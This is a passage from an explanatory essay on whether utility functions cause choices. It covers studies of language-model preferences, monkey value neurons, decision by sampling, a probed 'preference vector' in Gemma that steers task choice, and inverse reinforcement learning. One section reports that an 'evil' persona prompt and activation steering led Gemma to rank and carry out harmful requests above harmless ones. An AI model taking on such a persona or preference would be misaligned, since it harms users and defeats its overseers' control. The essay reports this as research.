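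The outcomes also differ. The contrast between a "good cause" and a "bad cause" is starker than the one between lives saved in two different countries, and models have probably had far more training on the first. Betley and colleagues also tested different models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Zhou and Ackerman used less expensive ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 9B. Running the writing competition on the models whose estimates shifted could show how much the difference in models matters.

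On the causal reading, if one inner value for an outcome produced all of a model's behaviour towards it, that value should influence any work the model does that affects the outcome. The writing competition makes such a value unlikely for the models and outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman tested. It could still be true that something in a model makes it favour certain options when it has to name one, but has little influence on how carefully it writes. Such a model would be more like the tea drinker with separate habits than the one whose behaviour towards tea all comes from a single value.

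If a utility function is a summary of choices, it is hard to say which choices it summarises. A function fitted to forced choices predicts a model's donation advice well but hardly predicts the quality of its prose, and nobody could have known this from the forced choices alone. If a model picks the option that favours one nation's citizens but writes equally well for citizens of every nation, an interpretationist might conclude that it has no strong preference.

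### Separating beliefs from utilities

So far, the researchers have mostly described outcomes as certain or made them depend on success. In many decisions the model is also unsure what is true, so its choices depend on its beliefs, as Sam's did with the wasabi. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in medical diagnosis.

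Suppose a model diagnoses a disease when its only alternative is to declare the patient healthy. Let a correct answer have a utility of 0, a false alarm −1, and a missed disease −c. If the model assigns a 10% probability to disease, the diagnosis has an expected utility of −0.9 and declaring the patient healthy has an expected utility of −0.1c, so the diagnosis is the better choice only if c is more than 9. If the model assigns a 50% probability, the diagnosis is better whenever c is more than 1. The same diagnosis could therefore come from a model that assigns a very low utility to missing a disease or from one that assigns this patient a higher probability of disease.

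Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of disease and, separately, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained a model's decisions over many cases. They assumed that a model is more likely to choose an action with a lower expected penalty, but doesn't always choose the one with the lowest.

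They found that the models' decisions fitted their stated probabilities and estimated costs to a substantial but imperfect degree. All of the models had trouble describing the trade-offs that best explained their own decisions, and the estimated costs explained those decisions substantially better than the costs the models gave when asked.

This is a problem for anyone who treats a model's answers about its preferences as a direct report of what drives its decisions. But it also supports using utility functions, because separating beliefs from costs let Yamin and colleagues predict what should happen if only one of them changed, as Lucas wanted economists to do with expectations and tastes. They report that the estimated costs helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve if someone corrected its costs, even though its decisions weren't perfectly consistent.

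When the researchers told the models to use particular costs, the models struggled to adopt them. Such an instruction might also change how a model estimates probabilities or reads the case, so its effect can't be attributed to the costs alone. And the probability a model reports may differ from whatever it relies on when it decides. Yamin and colleagues' results didn't change significantly when they asked for probabilities in other ways, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

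Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the preferences of a small Llama model. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained the Llama model to give the assembly's answers to forced choices. On questions it hadn't trained on, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. After training, it named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%.

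If the training had changed only the forced choices, we might expect the second figure to have fallen further. Some of the change may therefore have carried over to open-ended answers. But the model had already agreed with the assembly on most questions, so its old open-ended answers might have matched many of its new utilities anyway. Training also adjusts many connections in a network at once, so it could have changed the two kinds of answer separately.

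### Questionnaires and games

Economists often measure people's concern for others with short, artificial choices, such as how to divide money with a stranger. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the preferences that language models showed in 15 standard tests of this kind with how the models played three games:

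- In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone.
- In a collective-risk dilemma, they risk a loss unless they contribute enough between them.
- In a common-pool resource dilemma, they share a resource that they can exhaust by taking too much.

Preferences are hard to infer from a move in such a game. A player who contributes generously may care about the other player, may expect the favour to be returned, or may not have thought beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated a player's utility function together with the ways the player departs from maximising it perfectly. The utility function gave weight to the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The departures included looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move and sometimes choosing at random. The researchers gave the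 models 24 personas so that the players would have different priorities.

The preferences from the standard tests didn't consistently predict choices in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. This suggests that the games bring out something fairly general that the tests miss. Utilities fitted to language models may therefore still transfer in some cases, despite the weak results for writing quality. They may transfer better when researchers estimate them from decisions in which several aims conflict and the player has to think ahead.

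Something other than values may carry over between games, though. The fitted models describe how a player makes decisions as well as its preferences, so habits of play could account for part of their success. The estimated weights also varied between games, which we wouldn't expect if each player had one fixed utility function. And each player's persona specified what to care about, so the same instruction could produce similar play in all three games even if the underlying language model had no preference of its own about the environment or anyone's payoff.

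## Is there anything in a brain or a neural network that works as a utility function?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers can investigate what produces an agent's choices by recording activity inside a brain or a network and then changing that activity.

Suppose a neuroscientist suspects that a signal in the tea drinker's brain works as her utility for drinks. He could test three things:

- Prediction: the signal is stronger for drinks she prefers, including drinks he didn't use to find it.
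- Tracking: the signal changes when her preference changes. After six cups of tea it should be weaker for tea, although the tea is the same.
- Control: if he changes the signal and nothing else, her choices change as the utility function predicts.

A signal can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the tea drinker has a sweet tooth, a signal for sweetness will predict many of her choices, but it may stay as strong once she has had enough sugar. A signal that records a choice she has already made will follow her preferences closely, but changing it would come too late to affect the choice. Running a current through the nerves of her right arm might make her take whatever is on the right, though those nerves carry no information about which drink she likes.

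### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Neuroscientists had a theoretical reason to look for such a signal. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) explains that economic models assume a decision-maker compares all options on one scale, and decisions come from the nervous system, so one would expect to find the scale there. This inference guided the search, but it is shaky, because a machine that looks up its answers in a table can choose consistently without any scale.

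Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will still choose juice B if offered enough of it. In one session, the monkey valued one measure of A as much as 4.1 measures of B.

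Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three kinds of cell that the experiment found. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the two juices, chosen value cells follow the value of whichever juice the monkey takes, and taste cells register which juice that is. At an exchange rate of 4.1, they would follow these quantities, in units of B:

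| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 2 | 4.1 | A |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 A or 6 B | A | 6 | 8.2 | A |

A chosen value cell should therefore respond about equally when the monkey takes one measure of A and when it takes four of B. Those drinks differ in taste and volume, but the monkey would give up about as much for either. The three quantities explained the activity better than many others, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. The activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to look to get it, so the cells weren't simply controlling a movement.

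Later experiments extended the result to trade-offs between juice and either delay or effort. In one that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and activity in the same region reflected that trade-off. Brain imaging provides similar evidence in people. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) questions whether people have a common currency of value, but reports that overlapping regions appear to encode the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. Overlap in a scan is weaker evidence than a single cell's response, because even a small region contains many neurons, and different ones might encode the value of money and faces.

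Offer value cells adjust their firing rates to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell fires between 0 and 20 times a second. If offers of apple juice are worth between 0 and 4, an offer worth 4 makes the cell fire 20 times a second, but if they are worth between 0 and 10, the same offer makes it fire only 8 times. If later stages of the decision compared only firing rates, the monkey's preferences would shift whenever the range did. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that preferences don't shift this way, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adjustment. So if there is a utility function here, it consists of the firing rates together with whatever corrects them.

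The cells also help to explain how choices can be consistent. A cell that encodes the value of apple juice responds in the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water. If each drink's value doesn't depend on the alternative, and the monkey takes the drink with the higher value, it can't prefer apple to grape, grape to water and water to apple.

There is also evidence of tracking. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes experiments on orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour an animal associates with a juice. The response falls once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour hasn't changed, so the response must depend on more than the smell.

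### Dopamine and the slope of a utility function

The juice experiments measured exchange rates between goods. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014) measured von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, using gambles much like the ones that gave the tea drinker a utility of 0.7 for $50. The researchers set the utility of 0.1 ml of juice at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. They then used 0.76 ml as a prize in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and kept dividing the scale this way.

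Both monkeys had curves that were steepest in the middle. The monkeys took risks when the amounts were small and avoided risks when the amounts were large. The curves also predicted how the monkeys valued 12 gambles that the researchers hadn't used to draw them.

Next, the researchers recorded from 83 dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Such neurons fire more when a reward is better than the animal expected and less when it is worse. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called a prediction error. This time the monkeys made no choices. A cue showed the monkey one of three gambles, each with two equally likely reward amounts, and the monkey then received one of the two amounts.

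| Gamble | Gain over the average if the larger amount comes | Utility curve | Effect size of the response to the larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The neurons' responses rose and fell with the slope of the utility curve, which economists call marginal utility. If the neurons had responded to the volume of juice, the three numbers in the last column would have been similar. A curve based on a monkey's choices therefore predicted how its neurons would respond when it had no choice to make.

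This prediction is impressive, but it has gaps. Only 27 of the 83 neurons showed the difference individually. When the smaller amount came, the neurons' response as a group was not significantly related to utility. Stauffer and colleagues suggest this is because dopamine neurons already fire slowly and have little room to fire less.

The responses came after the juice, so they can't have caused the monkey to choose that juice. They might shape later choices by changing what the monkey learns, and the researchers showed that a computer model could learn the expected utilities of gambles from the responses. This is evidence that a learner could use the signal, but to find out what monkeys do with it, someone would have to alter the signal and see whether their later choices change.

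### Changing the signal in monkeys

In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory changed the signal in the orbitofrontal cortex by passing small electric currents into it. The difficulty was that cells that encode the value of juice A lie among cells that encode the value of juice B, so a current excites both.

The researchers got round this by using the fact that the cells adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. Suppose that in one session the offers of A are worth between 0 and 10 and the offers of B between 0 and 5, and both groups of cells fire between 0 and 20 times a second. Each unit of value then corresponds to 2 spikes a second for A and 4 for B. If a current adds 2 spikes a second to every cell, it should raise the value of A by 1 and the value of B by only 0.5. A monkey choosing between A worth 4 and B worth 4.2 would normally take B. With the current on, it would be choosing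 between 5 and 4.7, and should take A. If the experimenter swapped the ranges, the current should favour B.

Over 96 sessions with two monkeys, the current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range. The correlation between the difference in ranges and the shift in the exchange rate was at least 0.34. The monkeys might have defaulted to their more frequent choice when the current confused them, so the researchers also looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and found a correlation of at least 0.45. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers changed only the amounts on offer, keeping the same juices and leaving the electrode in place, and the shift still usually went in the predicted direction.

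Stronger currents made choices more variable, and when the monkey saw the offers one at a time, they made it less likely to choose the offer shown during stimulation. These effects look more like disrupting the decision process than adjusting it. The weak current's effect is much better evidence for the causal reading, because the value theory predicted which way choices would move and there is no obvious reason to expect the same pattern without that theory. Still, a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between sessions unexplained.

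The laboratory later reported that weak stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex could disrupt the comparison of two offers without altering the value of either (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*). So a change in choices after stimulation doesn't always mean that the experimenter has changed a utility.

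When WashU Medicine announced the 2020 result, it claimed more than the data showed. It concluded that values computed in the orbitofrontal cortex are a necessary part of choosing, and quoted Padoa-Schioppa's view that the same circuit is responsible for every choice based on subjective preferences, probably including whom to marry. A study of two monkeys choosing juice provides little evidence about how people choose whom to marry, and the claim of necessity has problems even for simpler choices.

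### When the region is damaged or switched off

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review the effects of damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. An animal that has eaten its fill of one food normally turns to another. Animals with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex do this much less, though they do well on tests of memory and rule-following. In another study, people with damage to the region chose between combinations of foods, and their choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) significantly more often than other people's. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this to show that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare any subjective value.

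That seems too strong. According to the same review, the animals' basic food preferences survived the damage. An animal that still prefers one food to another presumably has something to rank them with. The patients would also make circular choices if they had become less careful or less attentive.

Experiments on rodents have added to the disagreement. Gardner and his coauthors first found that switching off the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats did not affect economic choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result for the inner part. The same procedure did disrupt the rats' behaviour in a different task that depends on this area, so the method was working. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching off the lateral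 orbital area in mice made their exchange rates between juices erratic and their choices more variable.

These differences have no settled explanation. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. On the view they describe, the region represents the structure of a task, such as which cue leads to which outcome, and animals use this to predict many things, including value. A rat could then do a familiar task without it. This view would explain why an animal with damage to the region keeps its old food preferences but doesn't work out that a food it has just eaten too much of is no longer worth choosing. The view fits less well with the finding that a weak current shifted choices between familiar juices by an amount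 that depended on their ranges.

The orbitofrontal cortex is also only one of several candidates. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and notes that manipulating these regions also influences decisions. Several value signals don't rule out a utility function. A drinks machine could have two balances, and an engineer might have to tamper with both to make it reject tea. But if the signals can rank the same options differently, it is harder to say which one is the animal's utility.

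### Could a brain choose without values?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally chooses by representing economic value. Part of their argument is that experimenters estimate value from choices, and in most tasks many other things vary with it. A monkey expecting a better drink is likely to be more alert, pay more attention to the cue and respond faster. A neuron that tracks any of these will also seem to track value.

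They also propose another way animals could learn to choose. Suppose a rat gets food from the left lever four times as often as from the right. If each reward strengthens the rat's tendency to repeat what it has just done, it will come to press the left lever nearly every time. It would probably do the same if the left lever gave food only twice as often. The rat has learned a policy without learning any values, because its tendency to press left depends on which lever is better, but the strength of that tendency needn't measure how much better it is.

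Some recordings fit their view. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin found in 2015 that monkeys would give up water to learn the result of a gamble early. The monkeys combined the value of the information with that of the water when they chose, but neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex showed no systematic tendency to combine the two and encoded each separately. If that region supplied the common scale, its neurons should have combined them. Another part of the brain could still do so.

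Learned tendencies alone don't easily explain the effects of hunger and thirst. An animal that has eaten its fill of one food will turn to another without first learning that the old one has become less rewarding. Hayden and Niv could answer that fullness is one of the inputs to the animal's policy, as the position of the dirt was for the cleaning robots. The stimulation experiment is harder for them to explain. According to the value theory, the current adds more value to the juice with the wider range, which explains the shift in choices. It isn't clear why stimulating neurons that only register attention or alertness would cause the same shift.

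Psychologists had come to similar doubts by studying behaviour. In a 2011 review, Ivo Vlaev, Nick Chater, Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown arranged theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end are theories in which the brain computes a value for each option and picks the highest. In the middle are theories in which those values depend on what else is available. At the far end are theories in which choices come directly from comparisons, and the brain may compute no values.

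Decision by sampling, which Stewart, Chater and Brown had published in 2006, is one way in which comparisons could do the work. Suppose the tea drinker wants to know how good a prize of £20 is. She doesn't consult a stored scale. She compares the prize with a few sums that come to mind, and counts how many it beats. If they are

£1, £2, £3, £5, £10, £15, £30, £50, £100 and £500,

then £20 beats six of the ten and scores 0.6. A prize of £4 beats three and scores 0.3, and a prize of £40 beats seven and scores 0.7. So going from £4 to £20 adds 0.3, but going from £20 to £40 adds only 0.1. An economist would conclude that she has a utility function with a declining value for extra money. On this theory the decline comes from the sums she remembers, most of which are small because people come across small sums more often than large ones.

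If she has just read about large prizes, £200, £300 and £400 might come to mind in place of £1, £2 and £3. The £20 is then larger than only three of the ten, so its score falls to 0.3, though her circumstances are the same. Vlaev and others found something similar in 2009 when they asked people to bid for relief from electric shocks. People's bids depended heavily on how painful their other recent shocks had been and on how much cash they had just received.

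One could still call 0.6 a utility, since a higher number would make her more likely to choose the prize. But she comes up with it on the spot, and it depends on which sums she happens to think of. The monkeys that chose juice seem to have had more stable preferences. If a monkey judged an amount of juice by its rank among the amounts it had seen that day, widening the range should have changed its preferences, but in the 2017 study it didn't. The theory might still be right if monkeys also compare each offer with amounts they remember from earlier days.

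### Preferences that depend on the question

If a brain holds one value for each option, it should give the same ranking however someone asks for it. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's answers about gambles don't behave like this. They used pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
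| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Larger prize | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

When people saw two bets together, many chose the safer one, but they put a higher price on the riskier one when they considered each alone. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. They proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, but focus more on the chance of winning when they choose between bets.

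Many psychologists concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering a question instead of looking them up. This is good evidence against a fixed list of utilities that people consult for every purpose. It is less damaging to the neuroscientists' view, because Padoa-Schioppa also thinks the brain computes values at the time of choice. A person might compute one value for a bet when choosing and another when pricing it, or she might have a single value for the bet and distort it when she has to turn it into dollars.

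Those explanations make different predictions about the brain. If people distort a single value, a signal that was higher for the safer bet during the choice should still be higher for it while they set their prices. If they compute the value afresh, the signal should reverse along with their answer. The bets in each pair were worth nearly the same on average, though, and nobody would choose a free $1 over a free $1,000 just because the question was asked differently. People may keep such large differences in order because they have a stored value, or because the comparison is too easy to get wrong.

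Even a signal that passed every test might not be what economists mean by utility. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli made this objection in *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013) to proposals to replace the utility of decision theory with a quantity in the brain. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a signal that is almost always higher for whichever drink the tea drinker picks. One week the signal is higher for coffee, but the tea drinker has tea every day because she promised her doctor. An economist describing her preferences would still write u(tea) > u(coffee) after seeing the recording. The signal may show how much each drink tempts her, and the promise may act through another part of the brain.

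Fumagalli is right that neither number is the "true" one. Economists define theirs by her preferences, so no recording could show that they had the wrong quantity. A recording might still help them predict what she will do when her promise expires. But we can accept his objection and still ask whether anything in her head plays the same causal role in her choices as the weights of the discs play in the drinks machine.

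### A preference vector in a language model

Researchers can examine a language model much more thoroughly than a brain. They can record every number in it, change any of them, and run the same choice again.

Mazeika and colleagues had trained a probe to read fitted utilities from a model's activations, but the probe showed only a correlation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tried all three tests. They fitted utilities to an open-weight model, Gemma-3-27B, from its choices about which of two tasks to complete. The tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests.

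They then gave the model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. These form a long list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted utility = w·x + b.

The weights w form a direction in the space of possible activations. Gilg and colleagues call this direction the preference vector. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks. For tasks it hadn't seen, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training and tested the probe on that topic, the correlation was about 0.83. For a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 on unseen tasks and 0.87 on unseen topics.

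A probe could do well just by detecting the kind of task. If Gemma usually picks mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will predict many of its choices. To check for this, the researchers trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a network that represents what a text is about and makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for new topics. In an earlier report from the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe trained on a simpler encoder scored 0.35 on topics left out of the training, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on Gemma. A probe trained on the version of Gemma that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant scored 0.63.

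### What happens when the preferences change

Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preferences by adding instructions such as "you adore cheese". The probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In a subtler version described in the earlier report, the researchers wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, identical except for one sentence that gave the character an interest or an aversion. When they compared the two, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases, and second in the other four.

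Their most striking test used a prompt that gave Gemma an "evil" persona. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one they wrote on the same topic. For each request, they supplied an answer that carried it out and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average score of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones.

| Probe | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
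|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe scored the harmless tasks higher under the default persona and the harmful tasks higher under the "evil" one, although the researchers had trained it only on the default assistant's choices. A control persona prompt didn't produce the reversal.

The text encoder is a useful comparison, but it leaves some doubt. Its score also moved towards the harmful tasks, by about 2.2, without passing zero, so some of the change in Gemma may reflect the wording of the conversation and not an evaluation. In a separate test, the encoder's scores for true and false statements did reverse when the prompt told the model to lie, so a reversal alone can't prove that a network is evaluating anything. Gemma's score moved much further towards the harmful tasks, by about 5.7, which is better evidence, though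 the two probes' scales may not be strictly comparable.

The vector may also measure something broader than how much the model likes a task. In both models, it gave clearly different scores to true and false statements without being trained to. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that it generalises. The result might mean that the model represents true answers and attractive tasks as good in the same way, or that the vector marks whatever fits the role the model is playing. They argue against a related possibility, that the vector tracks obedience to the persona prompt, partly because steering could make the model choose a task that went against its prompt.

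### Steering the choice

For the control test, Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. They did this at layer 23 and ran each pair of tasks in both orders. At the largest strength they used, 6% of the average size of the activations, the model chose a task about 99% of the time when they added the vector over its words and about 1% of the time when they subtracted it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

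The effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other wasn't. When both tasks were harmless and the researchers pushed only one of them, pushing it down could rule it out completely, but pushing it up made little difference. They suggest this is because most ordinary tasks already score near the top.

These results are much stronger than those in the earlier report, where steering moved choices by only about 17%, on pairs between which the model was already undecided. The choice of layer may explain some of the improvement. The earlier report took its vector from layer 31, but in the later experiments steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Yet the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32, where steering works less well, perhaps because the model has largely made its choice by then.

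The results for Qwen show even more clearly that a readable signal need not control anything. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, yet steering along it produced no comparable change in Qwen's choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that their method may not suit Qwen's architecture, in which different inputs pass through different parts of the network. So far, the evidence for control comes only from Gemma.

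Even in Gemma, something that can control choices may not be what normally produces them. Suppose an engineer can make the drinks machine serve tea by hanging a weight on one arm of its balance. This shows that the arm affects the result, but not that the discs tilt the arm when she leaves it alone. The machine might normally settle most orders with a table and use the balance only to break ties. The push on Gemma could likewise overwhelm a process that usually depends on other things as well. It would help to compare the size of the push with the differences that ordinary tasks produce along the same direction.

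Gilg and colleagues found several other directions, at right angles to one another, that also track preferences on familiar kinds of task, and they claim to have found a preference vector, not the only one. A next experiment could erase the information along their vector and leave everything else in place. If Gemma went on choosing as before, then either something else normally produces its choices or something else can take over. If its choices became disordered, we could be more confident that they depend on the vector.

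The experiments also cover only choices about which task to do. Utilities fitted to language models often fail to predict how well the models perform, and nobody has shown that this vector affects how hard a model works once it has chosen a task.

### Whose utility is it?

The same vector influenced choices under each of the other personas the researchers tried. On average over six of them, steering moved the rate at which the model chose a task from about 5% to about 95%. In open-ended conversations, steering seemed to exaggerate whichever character the model was playing. Steering in the positive direction made the answers more evil with the "evil" prompt, but not with no persona prompt.

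So the vector doesn't represent a fixed set of values, just as a thermostat dial has no preferred temperature. Each new tenant in a house can use the dial to turn up the heating, but one tenant's setting tells us little about the next one's.

However, the personas only partly share this representation of utility. The "evil" persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, and the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, which is better than assuming that the two personas like the same things but still poor. When the researchers gave Qwen a sadistic character through further training instead of a prompt, a probe trained on either character predicted almost nothing about the other. They also looked for a set of preferences common to all the personas, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign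 of one.

A person's values also respond to circumstances. The tea drinker wants something else after six cups of tea, and we still say she has preferences of her own. But her thirst returns, and most of her other preferences don't change, whereas a few sentences in a prompt can reverse Gemma's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks. That reversal lets the vector pass the tracking test, but it is also a reason to doubt that the vector's scores belong to the model.

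Gilg and colleagues lean towards attributing consistent preferences to personas and not to models. Following Broome's function for a person whose tastes change with age, we can write the scores as U(t; p), where t is a task and p is a persona. Like age in Broome's example, the persona is a cause of the preferences and not one of the things being ranked. So we can use the scores to compare two tasks under the same persona, but not to infer that Gemma would rather be the helpful assistant than the evil one.

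## What could a machine that learns human values be learning?

Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to thousands of Gemma's choices and then altered its activations to see what changed. Engineers who want a machine to serve a person's values can't do that to her. They can watch what she does and ask her questions, and many hope the machine can infer a utility or reward function from her actions and answers. AI researchers call this value learning. Whether such a function exists and whether the machine should act on it both depend on how we read utility functions.

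### Learning a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reverses the problem, starting with a policy that somebody already follows and looking for a reward function that the policy maximises.

The observer needs to know which situations, or states, the person can be in, what she can do in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If she receives rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, the utility of the whole course of events is

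R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Her policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

A machine that learned how a careful driver weighs speed against safety could plan another route if her usual bridge closed. Copying what she does would be simpler, but the machine would then have nothing to copy when the bridge closed. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

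Economists estimate preferences for much the same reason, as Lucas recommended. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied too little to show how Danes behave when it is low. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to calculate the effects of other taxes. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips in the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. Using the function to recommend routes improved their quality by 16 to 24%.

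Learning values from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome has a reward of 0, every policy is optimal because none earns more than any other. Even after watching someone for a lifetime, a machine could not rule out this reward function from her behaviour alone.

Ng and Russell excluded this answer by adding rules for choosing among the functions that fit. One rule is to prefer functions that make the person's actions much better than the next-best ones, with a limit on the size of the rewards. Another is to prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. These rules give engineers a function they can use, but they aren't evidence about the person, who may well value many things a little.

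Later methods usually assume that people choose noisily, taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(value of the action). Under this assumption, someone with a reward of 0 everywhere would choose tea and coffee equally often, so that reward can't explain why a person takes tea 90% of the time. But Rawat and Rust point out another trivial solution, which sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. Tea gets log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and coffee gets log 0.1 ≈ −2.30, and the formula turns these back into 90% and 10%. This is a noisy version of Shah's construction, since the rewards only record how often the person does each thing.

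### One policy, many rewards

Many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if we consider only sensible ones. Suppose the tea drinker is always either at home or at a café, and γ is 0.5. Two observers propose different rewards.

| What she does | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walks to the café | −1 | 1 |
| Stays at the café | 2 | 0 |
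| Walks home | −1 | −5 |

The first observer thinks she dislikes the walk and enjoys the café. The second thinks she enjoys the walk there, gets nothing from the café and hates walking home. If she goes to the café and stays, her total is −1 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 1 according to the first observer, and 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1 according to the second. Both give staying at home a total of 0, so both expect her to go.

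The second column comes from the first by a method called potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. One assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 0 at home and 4 at the café. The reward for walking to the café becomes −1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 1, and the reward for staying there becomes 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = 0. Over a series of moves, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted at the next step, after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever she does. Since shaping changes the value of all her options by the same amount, it doesn't affect noisy choices either.

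*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a standard model of noisy choice in a fixed environment, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by the rewards for things that never happen.

Economists often choose among these functions by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. If they set the reward for staying put to 0 at home and at the café, they get exactly the second observer's column. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is far from harmless, because a model that fits the behaviour perfectly may still have the wrong rewards and make wrong predictions about a new situation.

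Suppose a machine can now drive her to the café, and she neither likes nor dislikes being driven. According to the first observer, she should accept, because she can have the café without the walk. If the second observer is right that she enjoys walking, she should refuse. But the shaping formula also allows the bonus of 2 to come from arriving at the café rather than from walking there. In that case she would get the bonus in the car too, and she should accept according to both columns. She has always walked, so we can't tell from her past behaviour whether the bonus comes from the walk or the arrival.

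Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models of choice this ambiguity does no harm if the machine uses the reward function in the environment where it was learned, but that nobody can guarantee the function will work in a new environment. This may be why a route planner, whose new trips are mostly on the same kinds of road as its old ones, can do well without identifying anyone's true rewards.

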